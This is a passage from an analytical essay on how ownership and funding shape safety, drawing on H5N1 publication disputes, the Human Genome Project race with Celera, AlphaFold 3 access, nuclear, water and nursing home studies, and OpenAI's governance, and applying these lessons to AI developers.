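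The US government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members feared that a terrorist might use the details, or that a well-meaning laboratory with poor precautions might repeat the experiment and let the virus escape. If publishing the details proved to be a mistake, nobody could withdraw them.

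In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to give governments time to discuss them, but it lasted about a year. The pause applied to new experiments and did not change the status of the two papers.

In February, a World Health Organization meeting attended mainly by influenza specialists favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions and changed its mind, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

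Several things had changed. The revised papers made it clearer that the ferrets which caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Supporters of publication also argued that health officials could watch for similar mutations in wild viruses, although few countries could test samples quickly enough for this to help much. Perhaps most important, officials had found no workable way to give the details to some scientists and keep them from everybody else. (An AI developer has an option that the journals lacked, since it can let people use a model without giving them the weights.)

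Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted, and that some of the experts who briefed the board had an interest in the outcome. NIH had paid for the research and also ran the board's secretariat, so the complaint was at least plausible. NIH's conflict of interest was similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's but milder, because NIH could not stop anyone from disagreeing in public and because other governments had a say. The Dutch government, for example, made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the final paper to *Science*.

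The board's review also came very late, when both viruses already existed and Fouchier had described the results at a conference in September 2011. NIH could have reviewed the risks when the teams applied for funding, before there were any results to withhold.

### Accidents, a funding pause and a ban

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, revealed that one of its high-security laboratories had sent anthrax to less protected ones because its staff believed the bacteria were dead. Dozens of employees may have come into contact with live anthrax, though none fell ill. In July workers clearing a storeroom on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The same month the CDC disclosed that its influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird virus with H5N1 and sent it to another government laboratory.

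The CDC investigated the influenza accident and found that a scientist had spent 51 minutes on work that should have taken at least 90. The scientist had a heavy workload and was under pressure to produce data for a World Health Organization meeting on vaccines. Staff then took about six weeks to tell the agency's leaders. This was an ordinary tradeoff of safety for speed, in a laboratory with no investors, customers or commercial rivals. The agency published the findings, which the Atomic Energy Commission would probably not have done.

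In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, in this case to spread more easily or cause worse disease. Officials could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review for risky proposals, as reported in The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

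The present rules are much stricter. After an executive order in May 2025, NIH refused new applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to its *Implementation Update*, and in June it began to suspend or end existing funding. A United States Government (2026) policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal money for any work likely to produce one of seven results, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if that could seriously harm society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and notes that it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

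Scientists must now state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. A new independent body will review the doubtful ones and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared to fall outside it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy contains far less about publication, with only a suggestion that journal editors consider reviewing such papers more strictly. The decision that caused the trouble in 2012 is therefore now made at the start, when the government chooses what to fund.

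Privately funded research remains a gap in oversight, as it was in 1976. A university that takes federal life sciences grants must report risky work even when others fund it, but the government only encourages institutions with no federal funding to follow similar procedures. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would need new legislation. NIH is also replacing the 1976 guidelines, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) asks how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions the agency does not fund.

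Critics think the ban is too broad. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the country should spend more on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work. About half of the 40 or so projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a list of regulatory changes, showed no NIH guidance on the policy by mid-November, and the suspended projects were still on hold.

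### Prestige as an incentive

Scientists who publish a discovery first get most of the credit, which brings grants, jobs and prizes. If the pressure to publish first affects research as the profit motive does, moving AI research into universities would remove less of the danger than it seems to.

In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to isolate the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. When the researchers realised this, they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and they still published first. The public learned of the breach only that autumn, from a report in *Science*. The original carrier turned out to be harmless, and NIH soon certified it.

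Prestige is a less convincing explanation for the H5N1 papers. Fouchier and Kawaoka would have received less credit for papers with the methods removed, and both argued for publishing them in full. But many people who had nothing to gain, including most of the board, also supported full publication. The pause of 2012 is weak evidence either way, because by then the two teams had finished the experiments that mattered most to them. The pause of 1974 is better evidence of restraint, since Berg, Cohen and Boyer gave up work they were well placed to do first. Pausing does not seem to have harmed Berg, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1980.

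A company can often profit from a method by keeping it secret, whereas an academic gains little from a result that nobody else can read. Academic competition therefore encourages transparency but makes dangerous results harder to withhold.

Defenders of public science can reply that these arguments took place in the open. Journalists attended Asilomar, and anyone could read the reasons for the biosecurity board's two contradictory recommendations. Franck and the other Chicago scientists had no public audience. Defenders can also point out that its grants let NIH enforce its rules without waiting for Congress.

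A funder can use its power over grants for purposes other than safety. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, NIH ended more than 2,500 grants between March and June 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to laboratory safety, and judges ordered it to reverse some of the cuts. The power also depends on how much of a field the funder pays for. NIH paid for nearly all recombinant DNA research in 1976, but investors and customers pay for most work on frontier AI models. Safety conditions on government AI grants would therefore bind university researchers but not the largest developers.

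## The Human Genome Project and Celera: a public body races a company

In the 1990s NIH again used its grants to change how biologists worked, this time to get them to publish sooner. It was the main American funder of the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would do the same job faster, and it later sold access to the results. The two sides did the same work at the same time with much the same machines, so their decisions are unusually easy to compare.

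The consortium had both public and charitable funding. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, as Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan report in *The Bermuda Triangle* (2018). The original 1990 plan was to spend about $200 million a year and finish in 2005. Celera grew out of Perkin-Elmer, which made the sequencing machines, and aimed to finish within three years. Craig Venter, a biologist who had once worked at NIH, led the company.

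### Two ways to assemble a genome

No machine could read a chromosome from end to end, so laboratories broke DNA into small overlapping fragments, read each one, and used computers to join fragments whose ends matched. Human DNA contains many repeated sequences, so two fragments can match even though they come from different parts of the genome.

The public project first divided the genome into pieces of about 170,000 letters whose positions it knew, then broke up and reassembled each piece separately. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, a method called *whole-genome shotgun*. Robert Waterston, one of the public project's leaders, told Genome Biology (2004) that this was like shredding Sunday newspapers and trying to put them back together. Celera's method needed less preparation but was more likely to join distant parts of the genome by mistake.

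### The Bermuda principles

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and funders met in Bermuda to organise the sequencing. Waterston and the British biologist John Sulston proposed a rule they already followed in their work on a nematode worm. Laboratories would put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online as soon as possible, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. The previous American rule had allowed six months. In April 1997 NHGRI, the NIH institute in charge of the project, asked its large sequencing centres to release stretches of 2,000 letters or more within 24 hours.

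This rule let the public laboratories find one another's mistakes and avoid sequencing the same region twice. Early publication also made it harder for anyone to patent a stretch of DNA without knowing what it did. According to the text of the principles in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, the rule was also meant to stop the large, publicly supported centres from gaining a privileged position over the data.

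Venter and Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist in the public project, objected to daily release, arguing that scientists needed time to check their work. Olson thought a laboratory needed more than a day just to find out whether its machine was running properly. Many centres did not manage daily release, and in 1997 some were still publishing only every three months.

Public bodies did not always share their data freely. In 1991 NIH itself applied for patents on gene fragments that Venter's team had sequenced there, and it pursued them until 1994. The German research ministry promised a group of drug companies three months' privileged access to its scientists' data. It lifted this arrangement for the sequencing laboratories by 1998, after American and British officials warned that Germany could lose its place in the project. Meanwhile Merck, an American drug company, was paying Waterston's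 laboratory to publish gene fragments within 48 hours, because it feared that other companies' patents would obstruct its research. Whether an organisation shared data seems to have depended less on who owned the organisation than on whether it hoped to sell the data or use them.

### Celera's terms

Celera hoped to sell its genome data. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, describes the terms that applied from 2001, when the company published its draft. Anyone could view the data for free, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

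Customers paid Celera even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said of the drug companies, "They didn't want to wait for it." Celera was selling a lead of up to two years. It could also download the public project's data for free. California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams* reports that the company admitted this had saved it about $60 million.

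In 1998 Celera proposed to release its data every quarter. Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, warned Congress that the company could abandon this plan if its managers, shareholders' wishes or business needs changed. As far as Williams could establish, a few early subscribers received updates in 1999 and 2000, but nearly everyone else had to wait for the 2001 draft genome.

### What the race changed

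Celera's announcement led some people to call for an end to federal funding of the public project, and Congress held a hearing in June 1998. Collins and colleagues used the Bermuda principles to defend the project, since a company could not be relied on to give all its data away. The project kept its funding but also sped up. The Wellcome Trust put in more money, and the project concentrated its sequencing in five large centres and moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003. It had previously intended to publish a nearly perfect sequence, but now traded quality for speed by publishing a draft first. The draft had many gaps and covered only about 90% of the part of the genome that contains most genes.

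On 26 June 2000 both teams announced their results at the White House, where President Clinton gave them equal credit, as CBS News later recalled. Scientists from the two sides had negotiated the joint announcement to reduce the public quarrelling. The teams published their drafts in different journals in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome, while the public project went on filling gaps and declared its work complete in April 2003. The market would probably have neglected this work, because there was little money in finishing a sequence that would soon be free.

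The truce did not last. In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued that Celera had not produced an independent sequence. Celera had cut the public project's assembled stretches into evenly spaced, overlapping fragments and mixed them with its own data. Waterston and colleagues cut up a finished chromosome in the same way and reassembled it. Half of the reassembled sequence lay in stretches of at least 421,000 letters, compared with about 2,000 when they used the same quantity of randomly chosen fragments. They concluded that Celera's fragments had preserved the public project's assembly work.

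Celera's scientists replied that this test was too easy because it used one error-free chromosome, about 1% of the genome. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues repeated it with all the public data and allowed for errors, and the figure fell to 6,800 letters. They said Celera's own 27 million readings, taken in pairs from the two ends of longer fragments, had put the genome in order. But they conceded that neither of their assemblies was a pure test of the company's method.

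Neither side's performance is good evidence of what it could have done alone. Celera's speed and low cost depended partly on data that taxpayers and a charity had paid for. The public project might have kept to its slower timetable if Celera had not existed.

### What Celera's terms cost later research

Williams used the race to test whether restrictions on data hold back later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 appeared first in Celera's draft and stayed under the company's terms until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. Williams compared them with 2,851 genes that had entered the public domain in 2001, looking at what scientists had done with each group by 2009.

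| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications linking the gene to a trait or disease, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| Share with any known link, including uncertain ones | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Share with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

If Celera's genes had done as well as the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more diagnostic tests. This comparison is probably unfair to Celera. Part of the public project had targeted medically important genes, so Celera's may have been less promising to begin with. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001, the gap in publications fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

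A second test compared each gene with itself. In simplified form, the equation is

outcome(g, t) = δ(g) + γ(t) + β × C(g, t) + error

where g is the gene and t the year. C is 1 while only Celera has sequenced the gene and 0 otherwise. The term δ(g) absorbs anything permanent about the gene, such as its medical importance, and γ(t) absorbs anything that affects all genes in a given year, such as a rise in funding. What remains, β, is the estimated effect of Celera's terms. They reduced publications by about 0.11 per gene per year, or 45% of the average, and the chance of a known link by 8.3 percentage points, or 22% of the average.

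The last test used only Celera genes and compared the 1,047 that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier publications on a gene did not predict when it would become free, so the two groups were probably similar. Research on the later group picked up once the genes were free, but knowledge about them lagged for years. The results are consistent with an extra year of restrictions causing the loss of a year of research that nobody made up afterwards.

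Williams puts the overall shortfall at 20 to 30%, although individual estimates vary more widely. One reason may be that companies seeking a licence had to reveal their ideas to Celera, which could have copied them. Academics were nominally free to use the data, but one was unsure whether the terms allowed her to share the data with her graduate students.

Some researchers may have moved from Celera's genes to others, in which case total research fell by less than Williams's estimates imply. The study also takes Celera's entry as given. If the company's arrival brought the whole genome forward by two years, that could easily have outweighed the harm done by restrictions on 6% of genes. The study examines the effect of access terms, which an owner can change. Williams suggests that a government could have bought Celera's data and released them, which would have kept the competition and removed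 the restrictions. The study also does not show that laboratories had to publish within 24 hours, since it does not compare daily release with, say, a delay of three months.

### AlphaFold 3

A similar dispute broke out in May 2024, when Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The model predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind had released the code of the previous version, but this time it offered only a website for non-commercial use. In a letter reported in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), scientists complained that they could not properly test the model. Days later, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

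They did so on 11 November 2024, according to Isomorphic Labs. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that scientists can now get the weights for certain non-commercial purposes, but only at DeepMind's "sole discretion". DeepMind's head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, said the company had to balance scientists' access against its parent's plans to discover drugs through Isomorphic. *Nature*'s editor appeared to offer biosecurity as another reason, but an opinion article in Undark notes that DeepMind never explicitly did. The commercial motive is therefore much better documented than the safety motive.

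Competitors soon began copying the model. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University started from the outline of the algorithm in the *Nature* paper, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Its project, OpenFold, released OpenFold3 in October 2025 (Voss 2026, *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*). Drug companies helped pay for OpenFold because they did not want to depend on Google, and Merck had reasoned in much the same way thirty years before. The companies get early access and some influence over the project's priorities, but the public gets the models, code and training data.

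By June 2026 there were several other models of this kind, including Boltz, Chai and Protenix. AlphaFold 3's website remained closed to commercial users (Buntz 2026, *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*). Boltz's developers have started a company that sells access to newer tools. In August OpenBind, which the British government funds, released a fully open model together with 717 new structures of proteins bound to small molecules (Colbert 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*).

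But the best systems may now be private again. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 that more than doubles its accuracy on a difficult test. Drug companies also keep much of their data to themselves. According to Iran's state broadcaster, citing *Nature*, a group of them trained OpenFold3 on more than 20,000 of their own protein structures, and the resulting model did far better than models that rely on public data. Open copies let outsiders check and improve the methods, but whoever holds the data still has an advantage.

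### Why openness was cheap

The Bermuda rule suited the genome because an ordinary human DNA sequence is little help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe. Nobody had to review each day's data for danger before releasing them, whereas the biosecurity board later had to review the H5N1 papers. People in the 1990s worried mainly about discrimination and loss of privacy, and the American project set aside 3% of its budget, later 5%, to study such ethical, legal and social questions.

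Mistakes made in the race could also be corrected. The race reduced quality mainly by producing a draft genome with gaps and errors, which the public project spent the next two years fixing. A frontier AI developer that published its model's weights within 24 hours of training would release them before anyone had time to test the model, and could not take them back if the tests went badly.

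## Power plants, water utilities and nursing homes: what ownership does to safety

One race cannot show how much ownership affected the result. Better evidence comes from industries where hundreds or thousands of sites do much the same work for different owners, and where accidents, violations or deaths are recorded. The leading studies reach different conclusions. Stronger profit incentives seem not to have harmed safety at American nuclear reactors and may have improved it. Public power plants, hospitals and water utilities break environmental law more often than private ones. But patients in American nursing homes became more likely to die after private equity firms bought the homes.

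### Reactors that had to earn their keep

For decades, regulated utilities ran America's nuclear plants. Officials set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its investment, so the utility lost little when a reactor stood idle. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, according to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. The new owners sold their electricity at market prices, so they earned nothing from a reactor while it was shut down.

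Some policymakers worried that these companies would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at the reactors that utilities kept. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as stricter inspection. After the sales, the reactors had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. These events are infrequent, so the estimates are imprecise.

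Most of the companies that sold reactors were already private, so selling them did not privatise them. Americans call a regulated electricity company a "public utility" because it serves the public, whether or not the government owns it. Hausman's result is therefore about stronger market incentives, not government ownership.

Reactors are expensive to build but cheap to run, so a working plant in a competitive market made a large profit on each day's electricity. A malfunction that shut the plant cost its owner the repair and the profit lost during the shutdown, and the loss grew if the regulator kept the plant closed. Hausman suggests that the new owners therefore improved maintenance, which prevents both accidents and idle time. This would explain how output at these plants could rise by about 10% without making them less safe.

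The improvement in safety is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller fall in emergency shutdowns. The fall was not statistically significant when they used only pre-2008 data or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to these criticisms. Neither side reports that competition made the plants more dangerous, although a small increase in danger would be hard to detect with such rare events.

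The effects of market reforms may also differ between countries. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, studied reactors in 38 countries and found that reliability improved greatly after reforms in the United States and Canada, but little or not at all elsewhere. Reliability is not the same as safety, but these findings are relevant to Hausman's explanation, which depends on owners working to avoid shutdowns. An older comparison that Benson cites found French reactors more reliable than American ones. It attributed this to France's standard designs and single national operator, which made it easier for sites to learn from each other. By 2009–2018 the order had reversed, with American reactors available 92% of the time and French ones 73%.

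Incident counts can also mislead, because operators often report their own incidents. Since 2006 every French *département* with a nuclear station has had to fund a local commission that questions the managers and informs residents. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, found that an extra €2,000 in a commission's annual budget raised managers' compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%, but did not significantly increase the care they took. A rise in reported incidents can therefore reflect more honest reporting rather than worse safety. Hausman's count of unplanned power changes largely avoids this problem, because it is hard to hide that a reactor has suddenly stopped supplying electricity.

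### Governments that break their own rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compares public with private owners. It uses federal records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals subject to the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 of the larger water utilities subject to the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusts for facility size, past violations and the surrounding county's income, among other things.

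| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act during the year | About 9% more likely |
| A serious breach, usually of pollution limits | About 20% more likely |
| Contaminated or wrongly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failure to test water or report on it properly | 29% more violations |
| A fine, after a breach of the Clean Air Act | About 20% less likely |
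| Formal action, after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were in serious breach in a given year, so a 20% higher rate is a difference of about one percentage point in absolute terms. The failures to test or report are probably the best evidence of how well a water utility is managed, since contamination may come from a polluted river that the utility did not choose.

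Konisky and Teodoro explain the difference by what it costs an organisation to obey the law and what it costs to break it. Their argument fits in one line. An organisation complies when

d + i < pF + r

where d is the direct cost of complying, i is the difficulty of raising the money, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and r is the loss of customers or investors after a violation. A private company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, so i is small. A public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or water bills. A public agency also has less to fear from r, because it does not compete for investors and rarely for customers.

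The chance of a penalty, p, is lower for public bodies because one part of government has difficulty punishing another. If a regulator fines a city's water department, the residents whom the rules are meant to protect pay the fine, and the regulator can hardly close their only water supply. Public agencies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, but Congress then granted it an exemption. The Atomic Energy Commission was an extreme case because it regulated much of its own work.

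In 1977 James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded from such cases that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible". If they were right, a government that wants strict rules might do better to leave the work to companies and regulate them.

The statistics don't quite prove this. Konisky and Teodoro compared different facilities, not the same facilities before and after a change of owner. Governments often serve the places and patients that private firms avoid, so public managers may have harder jobs in ways the adjustments miss. When the comparison included every type of large air polluter, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its figures broadly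 agree with theirs.

### Nursing homes after a buyout

A private equity firm typically buys a company with borrowed money, makes the company responsible for the debt, and sells it within three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened when such firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States. The study covered 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, who went into a home for a short stay. About one in six died during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

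Deaths rose by only 2% after private equity bought a nursing home, relative to homes it did not buy. But the purchased homes also began to admit healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care. Gupta and colleagues accounted for this by comparing patients by where they lived rather than by which home admitted them. Patients usually choose a home nearby, and those who lived closer to a private equity home were no sicker than those who lived closer to another. This comparison put the increase at 11%, or about two more deaths for every 100 patients, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

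The likely cause is the harmful cost cutting that Hart and colleagues' model predicts. After a purchase, nursing assistants, who provide most daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, while interest payments more than tripled. Care worsened most in heavily indebted homes. In 2007, for example, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings, which the chain then had to rent, for $6.1 billion. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care then deteriorated, and the chain went bankrupt in 2018.

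Patients and their families did little to punish bad care. They find the quality of care hard to judge, and earlier research found that they barely respond to the government's published quality scores. Governments provide three-quarters of the average home's revenue, at daily rates that do not depend on quality.

Private equity firms choose which homes to buy, so the result might not hold for the homes they passed over. Other studies are less damning. A study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of worse care, though it did not examine deaths. Another found that private equity owners increased nursing hours where homes faced strong competition and reduced them elsewhere. *Care or Profit?*, a systematic review by Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025), found only 12 American studies that met its criteria, so there is little evidence to settle the matter.

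Gupta and colleagues compared private equity only with other for-profit owners, so their study cannot show whether nonprofit or public homes are safer. Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in Australia, in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*. They matched similar residents from a group of 205,079 and followed them for their first year in a home. In cities, the risk of death was 13% higher in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones. It was 17% higher in the regions just outside cities, and there was no difference in remote areas.

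Residents of government homes were no less likely to die than those in for-profit homes, and in the inner regions their risk of death was 20% higher than in nonprofit homes. Yet they made fewer unplanned trips to hospital, which could mean better care or staff who were slower to call an ambulance. Fewer than one resident in twenty lived in a government home, and the matching cannot account for differences that the records miss. Still, the results suggest that "not for profit" covers at least two different kinds of owner. The same caution applies to Konisky and Teodoro's private hospitals, many of which were probably charities, since fewer than a third of American hospitals are run for profit.

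### When profit makes an owner careful

A reactor owner loses money when an accident stops the plant, whereas a nursing home can often fill a dead patient's bed at the same daily rate. AI developers are in between, since they lose revenue when their service fails but not necessarily when a model helps someone cause harm. Hausman stresses that the result for reactors depends on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant. A regulator with the power to suspend a model after a serious incident would give AI developers a similar reason to prevent one.

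Customers of AI companies have some advantages over nursing home patients. Many pay for the service themselves, and they can change supplier more easily than a frail person can change homes, which should help with faults they notice. Published safety scores probably won't do much about the other faults, because patients respond little even to scores that concern their own survival, and an AI safety score would often concern harm to somebody else.

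A public AI laboratory would be hard to punish, like the public bodies Konisky and Teodoro describe, especially if it were the country's only one. A fine would come out of the public budget, ministers would be reluctant to close the lab, and its managers could appeal to the politicians who had founded it. The regulator would need other penalties, such as stopping a particular project or removing the people in charge. A private lab could become almost as hard to punish if the government relied on its models. Konisky and Teodoro point out that regulators may depend on the bodies they regulate for critical services.

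The owner's time horizon also matters. Hausman warns that the safety incentive may fail at a plant that is close to closing permanently, because the owner has no future profits to protect and may skip repairs. Private equity firms plan to sell within a few years, which may have a similar effect. An AI company that is running out of money, or expects a rival to overtake it, also has less to lose from an accident next year. A company with a secure lead has more to protect, although its investors may be pressing it to extend that lead.

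### Disasters too rare to count

None of these comparisons measures the risk of a catastrophe. Hausman had to assume that reactors with fewer minor incidents are also less likely to have a major one. Bizet and colleagues note that severe nuclear accidents are too rare for much statistical analysis, yet three major accidents dominate the estimated cost of all the industry's failures.

A rough calculation shows that a clean record proves little. Suppose two types of owner each run 50 reactors for 20 years without a meltdown, which is close to the American experience since the sales. Each group then has 1,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown is p per reactor per year, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 0.003. The record therefore cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 400 per reactor per year for either group. One group could have a risk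 of 1 in 2,000 and the other 1 in 100,000, a fiftyfold difference, and both would probably still have clean records.

Serious danger can also build up without interrupting production. In 2002 a worker at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large rust hole in the top of the reactor's pressure vessel. A former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it was the closest the country had come to disaster since Three Mile Island.

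Lost revenue is also a weak deterrent to the worst accidents, because American law caps what a nuclear operator must pay and leaves the public to bear part of the risk. Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that anyone who believes the risk is low should be willing to let insurers price it. Governments could likewise ask AI developers to insure themselves, but insurers would have no past AI catastrophes on which to base a premium.

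Nuclear engineers can trace how a failed valve or pump might lead to a meltdown, and estimate how much each incident adds to the probability of one. AI researchers have no comparable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from everyday errors, and fewer errors may not mean a lower chance. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes for its customers but be more dangerous if someone used it to do harm.

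## OpenAI and Anthropic: companies designed to limit their investors' power

Two of the leading AI developers have tried to raise money from investors without giving them control. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge of its business, and Anthropic lets a trust choose most of its directors. The founders of both feared that an ordinary company would neglect safety whenever caution cost money. Both commercial labs are now public benefit corporations.

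### Why OpenAI stopped relying on donations

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and thought this was more likely if nobody needed a financial return from the research. Musk gave it $38 million in the early years.

OpenAI was in a race with Google before it had any shareholders. Musk later sued his fellow founders, accusing them of betraying the charity, and evidence at the 2026 trial showed that the founders had hoped from the start to overtake Google, then the leader in AI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

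Donations did not cover the cost of staying at the frontier of AI research. The trial revealed that OpenAI considered many other ways to pay for computing, including a cryptocurrency. Its lawyers argued that it had to adopt a commercial structure because advanced AI required billions of dollars in computing, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). They also said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google. In early 2018 Musk proposed taking control by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The other founders refused, and Musk left the board. By then both sides seem to have accepted that a pure charity could not keep up, and they were arguing about who would control its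 replacement.

The founders' ambition to lead the field created much of this need for money. The Human Genome Project planned to spend about $200 million a year, which governments and a charity could afford. A nonprofit that studied the safety of other developers' models would also have needed far less money than one trying to build the best model.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investment but capped the returns. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board had the final say over the business and chose its own successors. Microsoft became the main investor. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the arrangement, and one pointed to the about $200 billion in value it had created for the nonprofit, according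 to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That figure is good evidence against the complaint that the charity lost money, but it doesn't show whether outside investment changed how the charity made decisions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the right to dismiss him, and its directors owed investors no duty to increase profits. But Microsoft quickly offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein think many of OpenAI's best researchers would have followed. The dismissal also put at risk the staff's shares in a business worth more than $80 billion, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* points out. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors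 responsible soon left.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found OpenAI's board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about AI safety. This contradicts the common description of the episode as a defeat for safety at the hands of investors.

The episode is still relevant to safety because it showed how little the board could do without the staff. In Hart and colleagues' model, control comes from owning assets, but OpenAI's most valuable asset was its researchers, who could resign and take their knowledge to Microsoft. A board that stopped a dangerous model would have faced the same threat, although it might have persuaded more staff if it could point to a specific danger.

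Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, gave more direct evidence about safety tradeoffs when he left in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

### The restructuring of October 2025

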